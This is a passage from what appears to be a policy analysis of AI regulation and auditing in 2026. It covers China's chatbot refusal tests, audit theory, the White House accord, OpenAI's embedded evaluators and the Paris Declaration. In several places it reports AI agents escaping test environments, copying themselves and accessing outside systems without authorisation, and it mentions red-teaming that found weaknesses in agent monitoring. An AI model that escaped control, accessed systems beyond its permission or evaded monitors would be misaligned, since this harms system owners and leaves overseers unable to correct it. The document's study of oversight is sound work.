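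| What must happen before release | Documentation for models; from December 2027, conformity assessment for the listed high-risk uses | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence the public | Nothing binding |
| What authorities can refuse | Banned practices, and particular systems or models once they have found a problem | Public launch of a particular service | Nothing by itself |

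A chatbot ranks very differently in the two systems because of the harms in the third row. The EU treats a chatbot that discusses politics with 20 million people as a product that must disclose that it is an AI, while the CAC treats it as one of the most sensitive kinds of AI because it could move public opinion. A hiring tool that a single employer uses internally is high-risk in the EU, but it would generally need no filing in China because the public never talks to it.

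### One chatbot in both systems

Suppose a company builds a general chatbot on its own model, which took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. To launch in the EU, the company must meet the AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models and its transparency duties for chatbots, but it does not need anyone's approval.

To launch in China, the company first works through TC260's security requirements for generative AI services, which began as a technical document in 2024 and became a national standard in 2025. They list 31 risks, beginning with content that endangers state power or national unity and continuing through discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of privacy. If more than 5 percent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company may not train on that source. It then tests the chatbot in three ways:

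- Of at least 1,000 varied questions, it must answer 90 percent acceptably.
- Of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, it must refuse 95 percent.
- Of at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The third test covers subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to talk about anything sensitive. Suppose the company's chatbot refuses 279 of the 300 forbidden questions, or 93 percent, which is six short of the 285 it needs. After the company tightens its filters, the chatbot refuses 291 forbidden questions, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 legitimate ones, or 8 percent, which is too many. After more training, it refuses 288 forbidden questions and 12 legitimate ones, and passes both tests. The company sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests before the national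 regulator decides. The process often takes months.

These tests set a measurable pass mark that the developer did not choose, which Levy and Perl find missing from the major frameworks. But the pass mark applies only to what a chatbot says. None of the three tests would reveal whether the same model could copy itself to an outside server. For a model of this size, the EU's rules would probably not reveal this either. Above the compute threshold, a signatory of the EU's Code would have to test specifically for loss of control.

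### Restraint or control of content?

Because chatbots need prior approval, China's regulator, the CAC, can delay a chatbot's public release until the company satisfies it, without first having to find a problem. The European Commission lacks this power. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could offer it only to a limited group of users until the end of August, when it opened the bot to the general public after approval. The burden of proof was on Baidu, whereas proportionality clauses in Western texts seldom place it on the company.

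A regulator that approves products one by one can also stop approving them. For more than eight months, from July 2021 to April 2022, Chinese authorities licensed no new video games amid a campaign against gaming addiction, and they needed no new law to do so. The CAC could in principle do the same with chatbots, and faster than the EU could add a ban to Article 5.

However, the filing duty depends on whether a service can influence the public. A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only for its own research does not have to file, and OpenAI's agent escaped at that stage. The generative AI measures also do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights, because they regulate services. TC260 has begun to address this in version 3.0. An interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) points out that it sets red lines for downloading and using open-source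 models, but these red lines are voluntary.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and do not expect this to change. They judge that the government currently gives more weight to development than to risk. President Xi Jinping told the July conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, but he also compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. That September, the financial news outlet Yicai responded to American developers' calls to slow down with an editorial, *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026). It likened fear of losing control of AI to early fears of steam engines and cars, and argued that this fear was not a reason to stop. The editorial is Yicai's view, not government policy.

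Other Chinese writers want more caution. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, objects that researchers treat the dangers of AI as ordinary social risks. He uses the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor for what could happen, and proposes measures closer to nuclear safety than to content review, including safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that tolerate failure.

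The CAC publishes which services it has accepted, but not which it has rejected or why. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has ever held back a model because of a catastrophic risk, and the published tests give it little basis for doing so. On the available evidence, China has a stronger means of withholding AI from its public than the EU does, and uses it mainly to control content.

That could change without a new approval system. For example, TC260 could add a test for unauthorised self-copying to its mandatory standard for agents, and the CAC could then block the launch of any agent that failed.

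## Is AI risk management becoming a ritual of audit?

China's internet regulator tests a chatbot itself before the public can use it. Western governments more often let a company manage its own risks and then accept an audit report or a certificate as evidence that it does. Two groups of scholars criticised this approach long before it reached AI. Scholars of auditing argue that it tends to produce reassurance instead of safety. Writers influenced by the French philosopher Michel Foucault argue that calculating risk is itself a way of governing people, one that makes hazards seem ordinary and shifts responsibility for them.

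### Auditing the controls

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described an "audit explosion" in British hospitals, schools and universities in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. An auditor cannot watch every operation in a hospital, so they check whether the hospital has a system for supervising its surgeons and whether staff follow it. Organisations respond by making their work easy to audit, and this can change the work. According to LSE's *Reforming auditing risk management governance*, Power found that governments introduced value-for-money audits to learn whether policies worked, but in practice the audits directed attention towards measurable outputs and cost efficiency.

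Suppose an AI developer has a program that flags suspicious actions by its AI agents, and staff must review each flag within 24 hours. Last month they reviewed 490 of 500 flags in time, so an auditor reports 98 percent compliance. The figure is correct, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the program failed to flag.

Power also thinks that organisations increasingly manage risk to defend themselves. In his 2004 lecture *The risk management of everything*, he calls this secondary risk management. For example, the primary risk in surgery is that a surgeon harms a patient, and the secondary risk is that somebody blames the hospital. Power writes in *Risky business* that "reputational risk demands the management of everything", because almost anything can damage a reputation. After the financial crisis, *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) criticised the systems that large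 firms use to manage all their risks in one framework. These systems did not deal with how firms depend on each other, and Power concluded that the security they offer is at best limited and at worst illusory.

If Power is right, AI developers will produce better and better evidence of orderly risk management without their models necessarily becoming safer, and outside auditors will spend most of their time examining that evidence.

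Henry Rothstein, working with Michael Huber and George Gaskell, made a related argument about regulators. In Risk&Regulation (2006), he distinguishes societal risks, such as food poisoning, from institutional risks, which threaten the organisation in charge of preventing them. For a food agency, these are lawsuits, bureaucratic failure and loss of reputation. Rothstein and his colleagues call the spread of such concerns through government "risk colonisation". An agency that has to account for its decisions in public will expose its own failures, and then has to manage the danger of exposure too. The language of risk helps it do this. If the agency has announced that it will inspect only the most dangerous fifth of restaurants, it has a defence when an outbreak starts in one of the others.

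Risk-based regulation can be sensible, because no agency can inspect everything. For AI, though, it seems likely to lead officials to prefer measures they can defend after an incident, such as task forces and deadlines, whether or not these reduce the chance of another one.

### Governing through risk

Haines observes in *Regulation and risk* that people now discuss terrorism, environmental catastrophe and epidemics in the language of risk. Foucault's followers ask how that language changes the way people live with a danger.

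François Ewald, Foucault's former assistant, studied an 1898 French law on workplace accidents. Before the law, injured workers had to prove that their employer was at fault. The law provided compensation regardless of fault, and insurers could estimate how many workers would lose a hand each year. Injuries that had been seen as someone's wrongdoing became a regular cost of industry.

Robert Castel found a comparable change in psychiatry. Doctors had once judged whether a patient was dangerous by examining him, but administrators came to rely on combinations of risk factors in files, and the doctor who knew the patient lost influence. Pat O'Malley wrote about "prudentialism", in which governments expect individuals to manage their own risks, for example by buying insurance and better locks. Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller argued that modern states govern "at a distance", through accountants,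 experts and standards more than direct orders.

These theories are hard to apply to catastrophe. Oels (2013), in *Rendering climate change governable by risk*, explains that traditional risk management reduces a danger to a "tolerable" level and spreads the rest through insurance or compensation. Under this approach, a risk is acceptable as long as the damage could be repaired, at least in theory. Ewald himself linked irreversible harm to the precautionary principle instead. Oels finds that climate policy has also moved towards preparing for effects that governments regard as inevitable, which makes vulnerable communities responsible for adapting.

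Applied to AI, these theories predict that governments and developers will settle on a tolerable rate of incidents. They also predict that specialists who have examined a model will have less influence than managers who have read a file about it, and that companies, users and potential victims will take over responsibilities that the state could have kept.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good test of these predictions. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump had that same day ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

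The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). These layers closely resemble the "three lines" model that the Institute of Internal Auditors recommends to companies of every kind. In that model, managers control the risks of their own work, risk and compliance specialists oversee the managers, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the White House agreed on at a meeting on 3 December.

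| What the accord requires | Nearest role in an ordinary company | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Managers responsible for their own risks | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that ensures the controls operate as intended | Compliance staff and internal auditors | Team in place by 31 December |
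| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing | External auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this | Audit committee | A first review by 31 January, as an aim |

The accord's vocabulary also resembles that of ordinary corporate control, though nobody has documented a direct borrowing. The accord repeatedly refers to controls "operating as intended" and to remediating issues. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2014), a manual from the US Government Accountability Office, has one principle on monitoring and another on remediating deficiencies.

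The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm.

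### How well the predictions hold

Outsiders have moved from testing AI models to checking companies' controls around them, which fits Power's main prediction well. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), developers promised the Biden administration internal and external red-teaming "of models or systems", meaning that people would attack the models to find dangerous behaviour. Under the 2026 accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work.

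This change had a good reason. Agents got out of their test environments in the incidents of 2026, so the controls had failed and needed checking. The companies could also give the auditor a broader job, because under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor would "monitor model safety".

The December dates fit Power's account even better. They cover forming a team, hiring an auditor, announcing a roadmap, writing standards and holding a meeting. A company could do all five on time and have just as many escapes as before. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have nothing agreed to audit against.

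The evidence on reputation is more mixed. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give companies, customers and the public confidence in the technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "Safety is how trust is earned". It also reports that Anthropic's leaked stock market prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Listing a danger to everyone as a risk to shareholders is an extreme example of secondary risk management. However, American securities law obliges companies to disclose material risks, so the warning is weak evidence of why Anthropic works on safety.

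Lawsuits are a stronger reason to expect defensive audits. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor's report that its controls were in order would help a developer in court. This gives developers a reason to commission audits, but also to keep them narrow.

Rothstein's argument is harder to test. In October, the government's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This shows the public that officials responded, although the accord gives them no penalty to impose. But a government that cared only about preventing incidents would also start by asking developers to report them.

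The predictions of Foucault's followers are partly right. The accord is government at a distance in Rose's sense, since auditors and directors do the work that state inspectors might have done. It also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This shifts responsibility to some of the richest companies in the world, whereas O'Malley was mostly concerned with individuals.

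Castel's point about specialists fits an episode at OpenAI. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that executives disregarded staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack and pressed for faster testing. The accord's internal team could also be disregarded unless it has the authority to stop a test. However, the accord calls for companies to ensure that models do not hack other systems and sets no tolerable number of failures, so it does not treat incidents as a normal part of business.

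### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

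Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes work that looks more like Power's checking of checks, since Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment. But they will ask how well those tests capture deception and manipulation, which is a question about the models as well as the paperwork.

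Access is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

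OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know where evidence is missing.

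OpenAI has considerable influence over its own examination. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that is only embarrassing. Commercial ties could also make assessors cautious. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

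### Certificates and compulsory audits

Companies can already pay to have their AI risk management certified. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run an "AI management system", including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. Its main annex lists 38 controls. An outside body inspects the system, issues a three-year certificate and returns for yearly checks. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It can leave out a control if it explains why.

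Anthropic obtained this certificate in January 2025. By the end of September 2026, it had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. The certificate was still accurate, because it covered the management system, not the behaviour of any model. A customer would have been wrong to take it as proof that the models were safe.

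No published study seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer, but research on an older standard gives some reason for optimism. A 2024 study by Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel found that certification to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, reduced injuries and illnesses at American workplaces by about 20 percent. This is evidence against dismissing management systems as paperwork. However, injuries are frequent enough for a factory manager to see within months whether a new procedure works, whereas an AI laboratory cannot learn from a series of catastrophes in the same way.

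New York City made audits compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to select candidates for jobs or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 12 percent of women:

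Impact ratio for women = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4

American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. A rejected candidate could cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws, which gives the employer a motive not to publish.

Few employers published audits or notices. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that 18 had posted an audit and 13 the required notice to candidates. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law or were exempt from it.

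Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

Local Law 144 also confirms O'Malley's prediction about individuals better than the accord does. A candidate has to read the notice, find the audit and work out what an impact ratio of 0.4 means for her application. She may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

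### Audits that find real faults

Defenders of auditing can answer that a check with deep access finds important problems. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that three weeks of such access exposed real weaknesses in how the company monitors its own agents. OpenAI has since said that it patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). Power's distinction between the activity and its controls therefore needs qualifying, because examining a control is much more useful when the examiner tries to defeat it than when the examiner only confirms that it exists.

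Outside findings can also influence politics. According to NPR, some people called for new regulation after a recent outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research.

An experiment in India shows how much an audit depends on who hires the auditor. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to commission yearly pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for some of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The limits were the same before and after the reform, so they cannot explain the improvement.

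### What makes an audit substantive

These cases suggest four conditions for an audit to be more than a ritual. The auditor needs access to the activity itself, including the people who carry it out. It must be independent, so that it does not lose the next contract over an unwelcome result. The audit must apply a standard that the company can fail, and failure must have consequences.

| Check | Access | Independence | Standard the company can fail | Consequence |
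|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat after the reform | Direct measurements | Random assignment, central payment | Legal limit on pollution | Action by the regulator |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents, interviews and samples | Outside body that the company chooses and pays | Yes, but only for the management system | Loss of the certificate |
| Local Law 144 | Data on candidates | Outside auditor that the employer chooses and pays | None for the impact ratio | Fines for having no audit, none for a bad result |
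| White House accord | Not specified | "Independent", without a definition | Standards that the company writes | The board committee must see that issues are fixed |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Separate organisation, on terms agreed with OpenAI | Four claims that evidence could refute | A public report |

Apollo's pilot does better on the standard than one might expect. Mowshowitz notes that it will test, among other claims, whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute that claim. This test is far more demanding than asking whether OpenAI has a procedure for detecting subversion.

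The American arrangements are weakest on consequences. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). A company could then release a model that had failed its evaluation. Bad publicity might still deter it, especially if customers or insurers read the results, but publicity works poorly for models that a laboratory uses only internally.

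The six companies could fill part of this gap without new legislation, because they are still writing the standards due on 31 January. For example, a developer could commit to suspending a training run if its auditor gets more than one in 100 forbidden actions past the monitoring system. The auditor would then have a specific threshold to test, and the board committee would know in advance what it had to do if the system failed.

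## Has the language of risk weakened calls for restraint?

If a developer promised to suspend training after a failed audit, it would be using risk management to restrain itself. People who object to the language of risk expect such promises to be rare, because they think this language makes catastrophic danger look like routine compliance. Their charge is hard to test as a whole, since a critic can blame almost any weak text on its vocabulary. It is easier to test as three narrower claims:

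- Official texts lose their prohibitions once drafters adopt the vocabulary of risk.
- Governments answer demands to slow down with offers to manage.
- The public becomes less alarmed as the vocabulary spreads.

The autumn of 2026 is a good test of the claims about texts and governments because AI agents had just broken into real computer systems, which gave political leaders a stronger reason than before to go beyond routine management.

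### The Call for Control

In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI developers to arms manufacturers. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). The comparison was close to securitisation because he presented the product itself as a danger that justifies intervention.

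Støre then texted other leaders. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that his country would join (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). On 21 September, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They noted that AI systems had got around safeguards in tests and entered real-world systems without permission. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but described the danger as serious risks "if not appropriately managed", whereas Støre had called it a threat less than a week earlier.

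The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders used the word "mandatory" in a request about companies' own protocols, and did not specify who would make the tests mandatory or what should happen after a failed test. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) therefore read the request generously when it reported that they had urged binding safety measures.

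The threshold clause is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a developer reports that its model can shut down a national power grid without human help. The proposed institution would call a meeting, where the states might agree on a halt or on nothing. Meanwhile, the developer could keep training the model.

### Paris, seven weeks later

On 9 November, President Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories named the Call for Control among the efforts they were building on.

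| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Serious risks to safety and security, with the recent break-ins as evidence | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and loss of control; no mention of the break-ins |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with enough access for evaluators | A common evaluation framework; outside evaluation where "proportionate to the risk" |
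| Standards | Governments should coordinate them | Strict compliance with those that national authorities set or recognise |
| Capability thresholds | An institution could convene states when models cross them | None |
| Means of stopping a model | None | Shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use |
| Incidents | Shared reporting | Rapid alerts, and protected channels for whistleblowers |
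| Liability | None | Governments see a need to clarify who answers for large-scale damage |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None, though signatories will explore a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information |

The shutdown clause is the most important addition. In the text on Government.nl, developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", and the text includes pauses among its examples. The clause covers training and internal use, so it would have applied when OpenAI's agent escaped from a test.

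However, the developers promised only to be able to stop a model and did not commit to doing so in any particular circumstances. The promise also covers only models "within their control", which excludes a model that has already copied itself to someone else's server and weights that other people have downloaded. The Seoul commitments describe when a company must stop but do not require it to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both texts, so they have made both promises, but nobody can enforce either text.

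The promise of strict compliance sounds tougher, but it depends on national standards. A developer would have nothing to comply with in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised any standards.

### Who did not sign

A day after the Call's launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing signatories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Britain, France and Japan then signed in Paris, but the United States, China and India did not.

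*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta also did not join the Paris Declaration. Neither did the European Commission or 15 of the 20 countries that had first signed the Call, including Germany, Spain and Singapore. France may not have invited them all, so their absence is weak evidence of disagreement. The absence of the United States is stronger evidence, since Bessent took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

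### Did risk vocabulary drive out prohibitions?

Neither text prohibits anything. "Risk" or "risks" appears five times in the Call and twelve times in the Paris Declaration, which is more than three times as long. In this small sample, the signatories who used the word more times were also the only ones to mention pauses and shutdowns.

Older texts also give little support to the claim that the language of risk has weakened calls for restraint. The EU added bans to a law built on risk tiers. The Council of Europe's negotiators deleted both the planned bans and the risk levels from their draft. In New Delhi, governments dropped the word "risk" altogether and still promised no restraint. The Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" a model with intolerable risks is stronger than anything in the Paris text. Both texts use the vocabulary of risk, so that vocabulary cannot explain the difference.

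The claim also assumes that earlier AI texts contained a body of prohibitive language that could be lost. Governments have used the language of risk management in their AI texts since the OECD's first standard in 2019. Even the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause said that developers should build powerful systems only once "their risks will be manageable".

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 is a similar case. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a single sentence, they called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They named no remedy, so people who wanted better testing could sign alongside people who wanted to close the laboratories.

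Campaigners have since used almost the same words to demand a ban. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the advocacy group ControlAI, cites experts who see "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" and proposes prohibiting superintelligence to prevent it. Calling AI a risk evidently does not commit a speaker to managing it rather than banning it. But the word "mitigating" may have made the statement easier for company leaders to sign, since they could describe their own safety work that way.

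### Demands to slow down, offers to test

The claim about governments has much stronger support. In September 2026, several chief executives asked for slower development. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement. The leaders behind the Call acknowledged the warnings about pace and asked for tests, standards and a possible institution, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

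The UN's week of high-level meetings followed the same pattern, as *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes. A UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

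Defenders of risk management consider this the right answer. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the work on safe AI at the UN's July dialogue in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) responds to the executives' warnings by proposing that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. She and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to build a common baseline from the OECD, G7 and Seoul texts, UNESCO's recommendation, and the ISO and NIST standards that engineers already use.

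They have a practical argument, because diplomats could assemble such a baseline faster than they could negotiate a new treaty. The baseline would also be a form of restraint if failing the test really blocked release. But most of the texts on their list let the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable, and a baseline that did the same would add little.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the Call. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), its policy director praised the leaders for recognising that companies cannot manage the risks alone. But he also asked for binding oversight and immediate limits on AI self-improvement, and warned governments not to shield the companies from liability. Nine days after Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), in which public figures accuse the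 company of racing recklessly towards AI that improves itself.

Campaigners' demands therefore remained at least as strong as before, while governments' replies were weak. This fits the claim about governments but does not prove that the language of risk weakened their replies. Most of the countries behind the Call host no leading developer, and Kenya or Iceland cannot order OpenAI to stop training a model in the United States. They may have asked for tests and an institution because they thought they could get nothing stronger.

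### Is the public less alarmed?

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Concern rose and then stayed high while the language of risk spread, as NIST published its framework, governments met at Bletchley Park and the EU adopted the AI Act.

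Polls from early 2026 are consistent with this. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. In an NBC News poll that month, 57 percent of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Both polls were taken before the summer's break-ins, so the break-ins cannot explain the results.

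People can also support restraint when pollsters ask about ordinary regulation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The question did not mention extinction or an emergency.

These polls contradict the claim that alarm has fallen. They cannot show what people would think if politicians had spoken of threats rather than risks, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably influenced opinion more than any official text. The Pew and Quinnipiac questions are also about daily life, and someone who worries about losing a job to AI may not worry about humans losing control of it.

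Experiments can separate the effect of language from the effect of events. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms throughout.

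Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of doom distracts people from present problems, not how risk language affects them. Their headlines varied the kind of harm, not whether it was called a "threat" or a "risk". The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas citizens hear official language for years. The study is good evidence that a description of AI can change what people fear in the short term, but only indirect evidence on whether calm official wording reassures them.

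Research on climate language comes closer to testing the effect of wording alone. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to answer questions about "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" produced no more concern than "climate change" or "global warming". Replacing "risk" with "threat" in AI policy might therefore achieve less than critics hope, though Americans had heard about climate change for decades and had more settled opinions about it than about AI.

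No published study seems to have run the most direct test for AI. Researchers could describe one incident to two random groups, as a threat to stop or as a risk to manage, and then ask whether they support a pause. Suppose 60 percent of the first group would support one and risk language lowers this to 55 percent. By the usual standards of 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, which give the factor 7.84, each group would need about:

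7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530 people

The whole study would need less than a third of the participants that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

### Competition, lobbying and Washington

Competition alone explains much of the weakness of official restraint. Zeff and colleagues report that the leaders behind the Call saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its stock market and economic growth. Støre summarised the American president's position as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". A government that believes this has a reason to reject a pause, whether or not the case for it is made in terms of risk.

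Competition does not explain everything, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are rivals and all signed the declaration in Paris. But the declaration did not require any of them to delay a model, and none would fall behind by installing a shutdown mechanism that it could choose not to use.

Lobbying is harder to measure, but one example comes from California. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. They could not have released it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Google, Meta, OpenAI and large investors opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

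The bill's sponsors had used the language of risk to write a stronger duty to hold back than any the summits produced. Newsom used the same language to object that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings, which is the logic of tiers based on use, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Risk language thus gave him a respectable reason to refuse the restraint it had helped the legislature justify. It is unclear how much the lobbying influenced him, since he had also heard from supporters of the bill.

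California's next attempt, SB 53 of 2025, omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Two years after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI made a voluntary commitment in Paris to have a shutdown mechanism.

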